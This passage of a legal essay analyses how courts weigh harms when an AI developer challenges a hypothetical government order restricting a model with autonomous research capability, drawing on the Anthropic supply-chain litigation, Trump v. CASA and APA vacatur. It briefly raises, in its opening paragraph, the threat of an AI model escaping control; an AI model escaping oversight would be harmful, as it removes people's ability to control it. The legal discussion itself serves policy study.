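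Bray recommends this kind of gradual approach. He wants courts to set time limits on interim orders more often and to ask the parties to suggest milestones for reviewing them. He also suggests turning an injunction on and off at intervals to observe the effects. That could work for a rule whose costs build up slowly, but it would be reckless if an AI model might escape as a result.

### Compensation and a fast trial

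Security can reduce the harm on either side. In the stapler case, the distributor posted a $5 million bond, which would cover some of the supplier's losses if the injunction proved wrong. Bray describes a "no-injunction bond", which the defendant posts to cover the plaintiff's losses if the court refuses relief.

The government could do something similar if Congress authorized it to repay developers for losses from unlawful emergency orders. The developer's $3 billion loss would then no longer be irreparable, and the judge could leave the order in force without sacrificing the company's interests. Taxpayers would bear an expected cost of $1.8 billion in the example, which would give the Secretary a reason to check the tests carefully before signing. Officials can't promise the money without such a law.

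The judge can also shorten the period in which either mistake does damage. Under Rule 65(a)(2), which Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs* reproduces, a court may hold the trial early and combine it with the injunction hearing. In an APA case, the judge normally decides from the agency's record, so the final hearing may not need many witnesses.

Suppose the judge refuses a stay on March 10 but promises a final decision by April 10. If losses build up evenly, the developer will lose about $1.15 billion by then, instead of $3 billion. Multiplying by its 60 percent chance of winning gives an expected wrongful loss of about $0.7 billion. That is less than the $1.15 billion total for the conditional stay, and refusing the stay adds no danger from the model before the decision.

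A decision within a month is useful only if the judge can decide well in that time. If the case depends on what Congress meant by "imminent", a month should be enough. If it depends on whether a week of successful test projects shows that a model can run a research programme by itself, the judge may need to wait for the joint tests and take more time to understand them.

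## Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for labelling it a supply-chain risk. In spring 2026 two federal courts weighed Anthropic's losses against the government's national security claims and reached opposite results.

The department objected to the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its Claude models and said it could no longer trust the company. Neither case involved a capability determination, such as a finding that tests had revealed a dangerous ability, so the rulings are only analogies for the 90-day order. But they show what can happen when an AI company asks for interim relief and officials cite national security in response.

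### One dispute and two designations

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

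On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects. Anthropic received two formal letters on March 4, each based on a different statute.

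One letter used 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. The other letter used 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. That section defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

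Congress sent challenges to section 4713 exclusions directly to the D.C. Circuit but made no such rule for section 3252. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington and one in San Francisco, where it also challenged the two social media announcements. The developer in the hypothetical case could also have to sue in two courts if the Secretary of Commerce used both a new AI law and his export powers. It might win a stay of one order and still have to obey the other.

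### The interim rulings compared

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The law firm Wiley Rein summarizes her findings in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In Washington, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied Anthropic's emergency motion for a stay on April 8, four weeks after Anthropic filed it. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) gives their reasons.

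| Issue | Lin, March 26 | D.C. Circuit, April 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | Likely on speech, due process and APA claims | Not decided |
| Financial loss | Irreparable, as were the damage to reputation and goodwill | Irreparable but "relatively contained" |
| Speech | Apparently "classic First Amendment retaliation" | No evidence that the case had silenced Anthropic |
| National security | Doubtful, since the department had accepted the same terms for over a year | Weighty, especially during a military conflict |
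| Public interest | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured the government |

The courts agreed that Anthropic could lose money it would never recover. Lin found that three deals had collapsed soon after the announcements and that other possible partners had delayed talks, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. The D.C. Circuit relied on *NTE Connecticut*, the power-plant case, for the rule that unrecoverable losses can be irreparable.

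But the D.C. Circuit judges thought the size of the loss was unclear, partly because of what Amodei had said. He had told customers on March 5 that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw Anthropic as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store. A developer has good reason to reassure its customers after an official finding, but the government is likely to quote those assurances in court.

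The D.C. Circuit also treated Anthropic's constitutional injuries as mainly financial. The judges wrote that a hearing before the exclusion would have helped the company only to save its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that it was speaking less. Amodei had kept criticizing the department, but punishing one company can discourage others from speaking, and a court that considers only the plaintiff's speech will miss that harm. In her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Lin counted the chilling of open discussion about AI safety as harm to the public.

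The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. They noted that the department depended on Anthropic for updates to Claude and that the two had recently disagreed about military uses. They said they did not lightly override the department's judgment on security, citing *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban. They weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI, and ruled for the government.

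### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes can't directly explain the split in April, because the D.C. Circuit did not interpret section 4713 until September. But the statutes did affect the stakes. The section 4713 exclusion applied only to work for the Defense Department, while Lin was also considering Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Those two bans threatened more revenue and were less closely connected to military operations.

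Anthropic sued only the Department of War and Hegseth in Washington, but in California it also sued civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. A housing regulator can't plausibly argue that a court order over its decision to stop using Claude would interfere with a war.

Lin also had more chance to test the government's position than the D.C. Circuit, which decided on written papers. At her hearing, government lawyers conceded that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. But they would not agree to an order blocking the part of Hegseth's announcement that said the opposite, and told her that the department would "take action as needed". The D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain in their later briefs whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, which was central to the department's fears.

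By April 8, Lin's injunction had been in force for six days and had already stopped some of the harm. The D.C. Circuit judges didn't discuss it. A developer that wins partial relief in one court may find it harder to prove urgent harm in another, even though the first order could be reversed on appeal.

The judges differed mainly in the order in which they considered the issues. Lin looked at the merits first and found signs that the security claim was a pretext, so she gave it little weight. The D.C. Circuit judges accepted the claim for the purpose of balancing the harms and left Anthropic's arguments for later. A court may do this because a movant must satisfy every part of the test, but this approach can give an insincere claim the same weight as a sincere one.

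The judges also differed on what relief would require. Lin (2026) wrote that her injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. She required only a nominal $100 bond, according to Internet Cases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*. If the D.C. Circuit had granted a stay with a similar limit, the military could still have used its ordinary contracting powers to stop buying from Anthropic. The government's best reply is that Claude was also inside contractors' products, and ending each use separately would have taken time.

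The two orders left Anthropic partly protected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* expressed uncertainty about how they interacted. In practice, the government's central purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products for civilian agencies on April 3, while the Defense Department could keep excluding Claude from its own work.

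The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges". It heard argument on May 19, then asked for more briefs, and in June it added a second petition from Anthropic to the case. It ruled on September 25, 170 days after it refused the stay. The department had ordered its staff on March 5 to remove Claude within 180 days, so that deadline passed more than three weeks before the ruling.

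### The evidence of pretext in California

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its speech, that the government had denied it due process, and that the designation violated the APA. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

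Much of the weakness in the government's case came from its timing. Hegseth announced the designation on Friday, February 27. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memo dated the following Monday, and he signed the formal determination a day later. Lin contrasted this with *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering an immigration policy it already wanted to end.

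Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this email was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, as were Hegseth's earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and the government's later talks about using its Mythos model.

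The government's technical explanation changed during the case. On March 17, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of a tampered update. Anthropic had given evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it and that the department tests every new version, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models, so its only remaining concern was its distrust of the company.

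Government lawyers explained the timing differently. They said the department would have acted even if Anthropic had refused its terms in private, because a supplier that insists on a veto over lawful missions is unreliable. Lin replied that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance and praised its work.

Lin thought she could review the decision even though it involved national security. She acknowledged that courts owe officials deference, but cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Even with maximum deference, she found no basis for suspecting covert sabotage, and she thought the word "adversary" did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

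The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that he had considered any. The risk assessment came from Michael, but it was supposed to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

In an ordinary APA claim, a judge looks mainly at the agency's own record, which is unlikely to contain an admission of bad faith. For the constitutional claims, Lin considered sworn statements from outside that record. She also admitted Michael's March 4 email under the APA because the record already suggested bad faith. Much of the evidence, including the two announcements and Michael's contradictory statements, existed by the March hearing, so a developer that suspects a pretext can use such material before final judgment.

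The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the department without vacating it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the nuclear fees in *Allied-Signal*. She refused because the designation was wrong in substance, not just in procedure. She vacated it and also issued an injunction, since vacating the designation would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's separate directive.

This time the judge refused to delay the injunction by seven days. The government had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. A developer that wins a stay might later argue that no one has identified any harm from its model either. That argument would be weaker, because five months without an incident, like the uneventful Amchitka test, would not prove that the risk was small.

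Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in Washington, made the main criticism of the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he agreed that officials can't end judicial review by mentioning national security, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty could be real even if the supplier would never commit sabotage, and it is a good reason to buy from someone else. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in their private business.

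### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. According to The National Law Review, Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the statute by training it not to perform certain tasks. He thought the word did not require a bad motive, because Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product, not why. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent under the narrower wording of section 3252.

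The majority had already shown its reasoning at the May argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both points apply to every advanced AI model. The government conceded this in California, so Lin gave the argument little weight there.

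The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option and could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic said the label branded it a threat to the country, but Katsas doubted that it had suffered much, since its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. Lin had refused to infer from Anthropic's growth after March that it had suffered little, because her injunction had been protecting the company.

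The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same history. Katsas reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. In his view, Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term. Lin thought the continuing negotiations showed that the department would accept Anthropic as a supplier after making an example of it.

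Both conclusions can be partly right because the government did several things at once. A contract dispute is a believable reason for the military to stop buying Claude, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. It's a much less believable reason for ordering every civilian agency to drop the company and telling contractors not to deal with it at all.

The courts also disagreed about due process. Katsas held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Lin had found no emergency. She relied on another D.C. Circuit ruling, *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (August 2026), which required officials to give a company notice and unclassified evidence before labelling it a Chinese military company. The *Hesai* court nevertheless left the label in place while officials corrected the procedure.

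Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review raises a similar concern about software companies that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading fits the words "any person", which don't require hostility, but Henderson's better explains why Congress listed so many hostile acts.

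### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an alternative reading of the statute they could adopt. No decision on the rehearing request was known by early December.

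Granting a rehearing would normally set aside the September judgment, but it would not suspend the exclusion. Hegseth's determination has remained in force since March because no court has stayed it. Anthropic would have to ask for a stay again. If the full court has serious doubts about the law, Anthropic could argue that the balance has changed.

In the California case, the government appealed the preliminary injunction on April 2 but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, so the government would need a new appeal to challenge the August judgment. It is unclear whether the government has filed one.

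### What the rulings predict for a capability finding

If the Secretary of Commerce based his 90-day order on a test report completed in February, with logs of the model finishing research projects by itself, a judge like Lin would have the specific evidence she could not find in Hegseth's memo. In its own case, Anthropic could show from undisputed facts that the department misunderstood its technology. The developer challenging the 90-day order would have to argue with the government's testers about what their results mean, which is harder to win in a few days.

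The test report would not excuse the Secretary from giving notice. To act without notice under Lin's approach, he would have to show why the danger was too urgent to let the developer read the results and reply first. But if the missing notice were his only mistake, a court might follow *Hesai* and leave the order in force while he corrected that mistake.

The good-faith arguments that helped Anthropic in California would do little for a developer challenging a capability determination. Those arguments concern the supplier's motives, which matter under a law about adversaries, but a capability determination depends on what the model can do. A law on dangerous capabilities would therefore probably work more like section 4713, as Katsas reads it, than like section 3252.

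In Washington, the developer could distinguish its case from the April ruling, in which the judges were protecting the military's choice of supplier during a war. A stay of the Secretary's order would let a private company use its own model in its own laboratory, without putting the model into any military system. The developer's loss would also be broader than the loss of one customer and its contractors. But judges who called Anthropic's possible losses "relatively contained" might say the same about losing 90 days of research, particularly if they thought the model endangered the public.

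A finding may look like a pretext, for example if the Secretary attacks the developer on social media on Friday and his staff write the test report over the weekend. A judge who examines the merits early could grant relief on that evidence, but one who follows the approach the D.C. Circuit took in April might not reach it before the order expires. The developer should therefore also use its evidence of pretext when it argues about harm. For example, an unexplained delay like the one in the Orlando pharmacy case would suggest both that the finding is a pretext and that a short stay is safe.

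Some of the evidence that hurt the government in California would matter less here. Buying software from a suspected saboteur makes no sense, but an agency might sincerely believe that a model is dangerous and want to use it for that reason. So a military request for access to the restricted model would not show that the Secretary's finding was false.

The hardest case would be one in which an official who wants to punish the developer also has a sound test result. Once a developer shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the order, the government must prove that it would have issued the order anyway. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), which Lin distinguished, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government despite hostile remarks in talking points about an order on federal unions, because the order had a legitimate security basis. A strong test report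 could have the same effect. The Secretary would have much more trouble defending an order if he had taken no action against a rival's model with the same score.

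## Whom the order protects after Trump v. CASA

The 90-day order names one developer, so a judge who blocks it protects only that company. Suppose instead that the Secretary issues a rule suspending internal use of every model above a certain test score. Five developers have such models, and only one sues. A judge who thinks the rule is probably unlawful could block it for the developer that sued or for all five.

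Judges often protected everyone by issuing universal injunctions until the U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that practice in June 2025. The Court did not decide whether judges can still suspend or cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

### The reasoning in CASA

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in three states issued injunctions barring officials from applying it to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow those injunctions to the people, associations and states that had sued, but did not ask it to decide whether the order was constitutional.

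Justice Barrett, writing for six justices in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), concluded that universal injunctions "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has granted to federal courts". That authority comes from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts power over suits in equity, the branch of English law that produced the injunction. Barrett read the Act as allowing only relief similar to what English equity courts granted at the time. Those courts generally limited their rulings to the parties in the suit, and she found no universal injunctions in eighteenth- or nineteenth-century practice.

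The closest historical parallel to the universal injunction was the bill of peace, a suit that could settle the rights of a whole group, such as the tenants of one manor. Justice Barrett thought it had developed into the modern class action, which has its own safeguards. A judge who protected everyone without certifying a class would bypass those safeguards.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that this historical test would also rule out injunctions the Court has long accepted. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Court let a judge stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law, which English equity courts had not done. Barrett answered that *Young* rested on a line of nineteenth-century American cases. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni 2026) argues that this answer weakens the majority's historical argument, because it relies on practice that developed decades after 1789.

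### Complete relief

A court may still give the plaintiff complete relief, even if other people benefit incidentally. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music. A judge who orders the neighbour to turn it down for one plaintiff can't avoid helping everyone else on the street.

Some government decisions are equally hard to divide. Sohoni's example is the citizenship question that officials wanted to add to the census, which a judge could only allow or block. In other cases a narrower order is possible in theory but would not work. The states in *CASA* argued that because families move across state lines, an injunction covering only some states would still leave the states that sued with costs from the policy. The justices sent that argument back to the lower courts, and the Ninth Circuit then upheld a universal injunction for the states that had sued there.

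However, Barrett also wrote that complete relief is the most a court can give, and a plaintiff has no guarantee of getting it.

A judge can let one of the five AI developers resume work without changing anything for the others, because each runs its own model. Relief is harder to limit to the plaintiff when the restriction reaches it through another company, as it did for Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June export directive. Because the export law excludes the APA, Legion could have won only an ordinary injunction, to which *CASA* applies directly. A judge could have ordered officials to let Anthropic serve Legion's Canadian programmers. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it might not have restored access to its models for one customer. Legion could then have argued that only suspending the whole directive would give it complete relief.

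*CASA* would also apply directly if the President suspended all five models himself, because he is not an agency under the APA. A judge could then generally protect only the developer that sued.

### Irreparable harm to the government

The government asked for a stay in *CASA*, so it had to meet the *Nken* test, including irreparable harm. Barrett found that harm in the breadth of the injunctions, which probably exceeded the judges' powers and stopped the government from applying its policy to people who were not parties to the cases. She did not require the government to show that the policy was lawful.

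Sotomayor replied that officials lose nothing they are entitled to when a court stops them from enforcing a plainly unconstitutional order. In June 2026 the Court held the citizenship order unconstitutional, again by six votes to three, according to The Straits Times' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges again*. In hindsight, the harm that justified the 2025 stay was that the government could not apply an unlawful policy more widely.

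The Secretary could use this part of *CASA* against a universal injunction without proving that any of the five models is dangerous. It would help him less against an injunction that protected only the plaintiff, because the harm Barrett described came from protecting people who had not sued. He would then need evidence about the plaintiff's model, or the broader argument that the government is harmed whenever a court stops it from enforcing a policy.

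### Class actions, associations and states

Barrett's opinion left class actions available, and lawyers used them at once. The Court had delayed the citizenship order's start by 30 days. Thirteen days after the ruling, a federal judge in New Hampshire issued an injunction protecting a nationwide class of affected children.

A judge may not have to finish deciding whether a class is proper before protecting it. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), a case about deportations to El Salvador, the Supreme Court said that courts "may issue temporary relief to a putative class", meaning a proposed class that no judge has yet certified. Sohoni points out that *CASA* did not overrule that decision and that four justices in *CASA* expected such orders to continue.

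Class actions work better for children and deportees than for AI developers. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a class must be so large that joining every member in the case would be impracticable. Judges often accept 40 members and rarely accept fewer than 20. Five developers would have to sue in their own names, together or separately, which companies of their size can easily afford. The people who use a restricted model could form a class of millions, but they would have to show that losing one model for 90 days causes them irreparable harm.

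A trade association could sue for its members instead, so that no company has to sue the Secretary in its own name. *CASA* did not decide whether an association can get relief for members it has not identified, so an association of AI developers should list the members it wants the court to protect. It also has to show that the court can decide the case without each member taking part. This is easy if the association argues that Congress never authorized the rule, but much harder if it argues that the tests gave wrong results for particular models.

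States can also sue over their own injuries, and *CASA* did not change the law on that subject. A state university that used one of the models for medical research would have a plausible claim. Complete relief for the university would probably be access to that model, which the judge could grant without restoring access to the other four.

### What it means to set aside a rule

The APA may offer a more direct way to protect all five developers. Section 706 requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law. Judges have traditionally taken this to mean vacatur, which cancels the action for everyone. The government reads it to mean that a judge should disregard the action when deciding the case and give a remedy only to the plaintiff.

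Administrations of both parties have defended the narrower reading. The Justice Department adopted it as policy in 2018, and the Solicitor General, the government's chief lawyer in the Supreme Court, argued for it in *United States v. Texas* in 2022. Chief Justice Roberts called the position "fairly radical". He joked that judges on the D.C. Circuit, where he used to sit, cancelled rules "five times before breakfast", according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025).

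The narrower reading relies on the structure of the statute. Harrison (2020), in *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act Does Not Call for Universal Injunctions*, argues that section 703 deals with remedies and section 706 does not. Section 703 mentions declaratory judgments, injunctions and habeas corpus but not vacatur. Justice Gorsuch made the same point in a 2023 opinion in *Texas* that Justices Thomas and Barrett joined. He doubted that Congress would list the ordinary remedies in one section and hide the most powerful one in another.

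This argument is weaker than it looks, because section 703 allows "any applicable form of legal action" and introduces its list with "including". Congress had also already used "set aside" in a 1906 law that let courts "set aside, annul, or suspend" decisions of the federal railway regulator. The words beside "set aside" suggest cancelling a decision, not ignoring it.

Defenders of vacatur often compare a judge reviewing an agency to an appeals court, which cancels a trial judge's judgment if it finds the judgment wrong. If the comparison holds, vacatur is not an equitable remedy and the limits in *CASA* do not apply. Harrison accepts that appeals courts can vacate judgments, but he thinks their power over an agency's decision depends on the form of the proceeding. Congress might therefore strengthen the case for vacatur by sending challenges to AI findings straight to the courts of appeals.

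The two sides also disagree about what judges did before Congress passed the APA in 1946. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court treated section 706 as adopting the practice of the time. Harrison writes that vacatur of rules was unknown then and for at least two decades afterwards. Ilan Wurman, another law professor, traces the idea of setting aside a regulation to two statutes that Congress passed on the same day in 1938. One, on wages and hours, let judges set aside a regulation only "in so far as it is applicable to the petitioner", as quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (2026).

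Wurman's example can support either side. It shows that Congress knew about party-specific relief in 1938, but it left those limiting words out of the APA eight years later. Sohoni reads several court orders from before 1946 as cancelling rules for everyone, and Justice Kavanaugh agrees that vacatur was not new when Congress passed the APA.

Practice after 1946 gives vacatur its best support. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld an order that had "vacated and set aside" federal rules on broadcast giveaway programmes. By 1989 the D.C. Circuit called vacatur the ordinary result when a regulation is unlawful. Ronald Levin, an administrative law scholar, thinks relief for everyone became firmly established after a 1967 Supreme Court case about drug labels. Sohoni adds that if nineteenth-century cases could help Barrett interpret a 1789 law, decades of practice under the APA should count too. But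 Barrett may have relied on later cases only to protect *Young*, and a majority that wanted to limit vacatur could decline to apply the same reasoning to the APA.

Kavanaugh's main practical argument concerns plaintiffs whom a rule does not regulate. Suppose a safety group challenges the AI rule because it sets the qualifying test score so high that dangerous models escape regulation. An order forbidding the Secretary to enforce the rule against the group would achieve nothing, because the group has no model. A court that couldn't cancel the rule might have no useful remedy.

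A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation proposes, as a compromise, that a judge be allowed to vacate an action only when the plaintiff cannot otherwise get complete relief. The safety group would still have a remedy under this rule, but the four developers that stayed out of court would get no help, because the fifth can get complete relief from an order covering its own model.

The justices' votes are hard to predict. Barrett joined Gorsuch in doubting vacatur in 2023 and wrote *CASA* in 2025. But in August 2025, in the dispute over cancelled research grants, she wrote that a judge who finds agency guidance unlawful "may vacate the guidance, preventing the agency from using it going forward". Sohoni counts at least five justices who seemed to assume in that case that vacatur was available, although the government's broader argument was not before them.

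### Whether interim relief is as broad

On March 10 the rule is still under challenge, so the developer needs a section 705 postponement, not vacatur. Its lawyers would argue that relief under section 705 protects the same people during the case that relief under section 706 protects at the end. A judge may postpone the effective date of "an agency action", and a rule has one effective date for everyone it covers. The first sentence of section 705 uses almost the same words to let an agency postpone its own action, and an agency normally does so for everyone.

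The government can argue that section 705 of the APA limits a court's relief to the parties who sued. The section lets a court act only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", a condition it does not place on agencies, and the injury a plaintiff proves is usually its own. The House committee that reported on the APA in 1946 also expected this relief to be "normally, if not always" limited to the parties who complained. That is strong evidence of what the committee intended, but Congress did not write a limit to those parties into the statute.

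The Supreme Court has granted both stays that suspend a whole rule and stays that protect only the applicants. In 2016 it suspended an entire federal rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. In *Ohio v. EPA* in 2024, it suspended enforcement of a federal ozone plan only against the states and companies that had applied. The Court did not explain the scope of either order.

The final remedy also affects this argument. If the Supreme Court rejects vacatur, judges will struggle to justify protecting all five developers in March when a final judgment in the autumn could protect only one. If it approves vacatur, the government can still argue that a judge should grant narrower relief before deciding who is right. That argument has some force for a safety rule, because postponing the rule for everyone exposes the public to the whole danger based on a prediction about who will win.

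### Court rulings since CASA

Since *CASA*, judges have continued to suspend agency decisions for everyone. An early example is *Cabrera v. U.S. Department of Labor*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In May 2025 the Labor Department moved to close 99 privately run centres of Job Corps, a training programme for young people, and seven students sued. At a hearing twelve days after *CASA*, Judge Dabney Friedrich doubted that she could issue a limited order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Mulls Limited Injunction in Lawsuit Over Job Corps Cuts* (2025). On July 25 she stayed the closures under section 705.

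In *Meet the new nationwide injunction same as the old nationwide injunction*, the law firm Crowell & Moring equated the result with the old nationwide injunction. In practice that is right, since seven plaintiffs had stopped a national policy. But the legal basis was different, and Friedrich still had to find that the students met the usual four-factor test.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, also kept relief broad in *Doe v. Trump* (2025), a later citizenship case. It refused to limit APA relief to the members the associations had identified, according to Mondaq's *Another court rules CASA does not limit universal relief available under the APA*. The court in that article's main case went further, holding that *CASA* does not limit APA relief, whether a judge grants it before or after final judgment.

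Similar orders followed in 2026. When six people from Myanmar won their case in January, Judge Kennelly postponed the Secretary's decision to end the protections, not just its application to the six. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had reasoned in the Venezuelan case that protecting only the plaintiffs would rewrite the decision in a form the immigration statute did not allow. It would be risky for a developer to rely heavily on that ruling, because in October 2026 the Supreme Court vacated a Ninth Circuit decision about the same Venezuelan protections (Eakin, 2026, *Justices Vacate 9th Circ. Ruling On Noem's TPS Authority*).

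The strongest recent support for vacatur is *Texas Medical v. Tyler*, which the full Fifth Circuit decided in August 2026. Texas doctors and air-ambulance companies had challenged federal rules on how insurers calculate a payment figure used in billing disputes. The court confirmed that vacatur is the default remedy in the circuit. It rejected warnings of disruption, writing that the APA "does not embrace a too-big-to-vacate principle".

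Judge James Ho joined the ruling but explained why he doubted the precedent behind it. He saw no controversy in vacating an order against a particular party. He thought vacating a rule was different, because it helps people who never came to court and because challengers need to win only one suit while the government has to win them all.

### The petition before the Supreme Court

In October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Texas case. It accepts that parts of the payment rules are unlawful and challenges only the remedy. According to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court. Why Regulated Businesses Should Care* (2026), this makes the case a cleaner test of the remedy than *Texas*, which the justices decided on other grounds.

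The government mainly argues that section 706 does not authorize courts to vacate a rule for everyone. Alternatively, it argues that vacatur is discretionary, so a plaintiff should have to justify it. Even the alternative argument would change many cases, since a developer could prove that an AI rule was unlawful and still have to explain why the judge should vacate it.

The question was still undecided in early December 2026, and until the Supreme Court rules, a developer's rights depend partly on where it sues. The challengers' responses were due on December 14, and the justices were likely to consider the petition early in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026). A statistical model in Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) estimates a 76 percent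 chance that they will take the case, compared with a base rate of about 4 percent. If they accept it after mid-January, they would normally hear it in the term that begins in October 2027.

### Applying the law to three kinds of finding

*CASA* matters least when the Secretary issues an order against one developer. A judge who suspends the order protects the company that sued, and any benefit to its customers is incidental. Even Judge Ho accepts vacatur of such an order. Judge Lin's vacatur of Anthropic's supply-chain designation is an example.

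The rule that covers all five developers raises the full dispute over whether relief can extend beyond the parties. In a court that accepts universal postponement, one suit would postpone the rule for every model above the test score, including a sixth developer's model that reached that score in April, even though the judge had seen no evidence about that model in March. In a court that limits relief to the parties, the rule would still apply to the other developers, and it would apply to the sixth as soon as its model reached the score.

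The Secretary can avoid this problem by issuing five separate orders. Each developer would then have to challenge its own order, and a judge who suspended one would leave the other four in force. But the Secretary would need evidence about each model, and a mistake in one set of tests would be easier to see. Developers should also check whether a document the Secretary calls an order may legally be a rule, because the APA's definition of a rule includes some statements that apply to a single party.

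A finding about a class of models is the hardest to suspend for some developers and not others. Suppose the Secretary tests three models, concludes that every model trained with a certain method can do AI research without human help, and restricts the whole class. If a developer's model was not among the three and differs from them in an important way, a judge could suspend the finding for that model alone. But if the testers gave all three models part of the answer, the mistake affects the entire finding, and suspending it for one company makes little sense.

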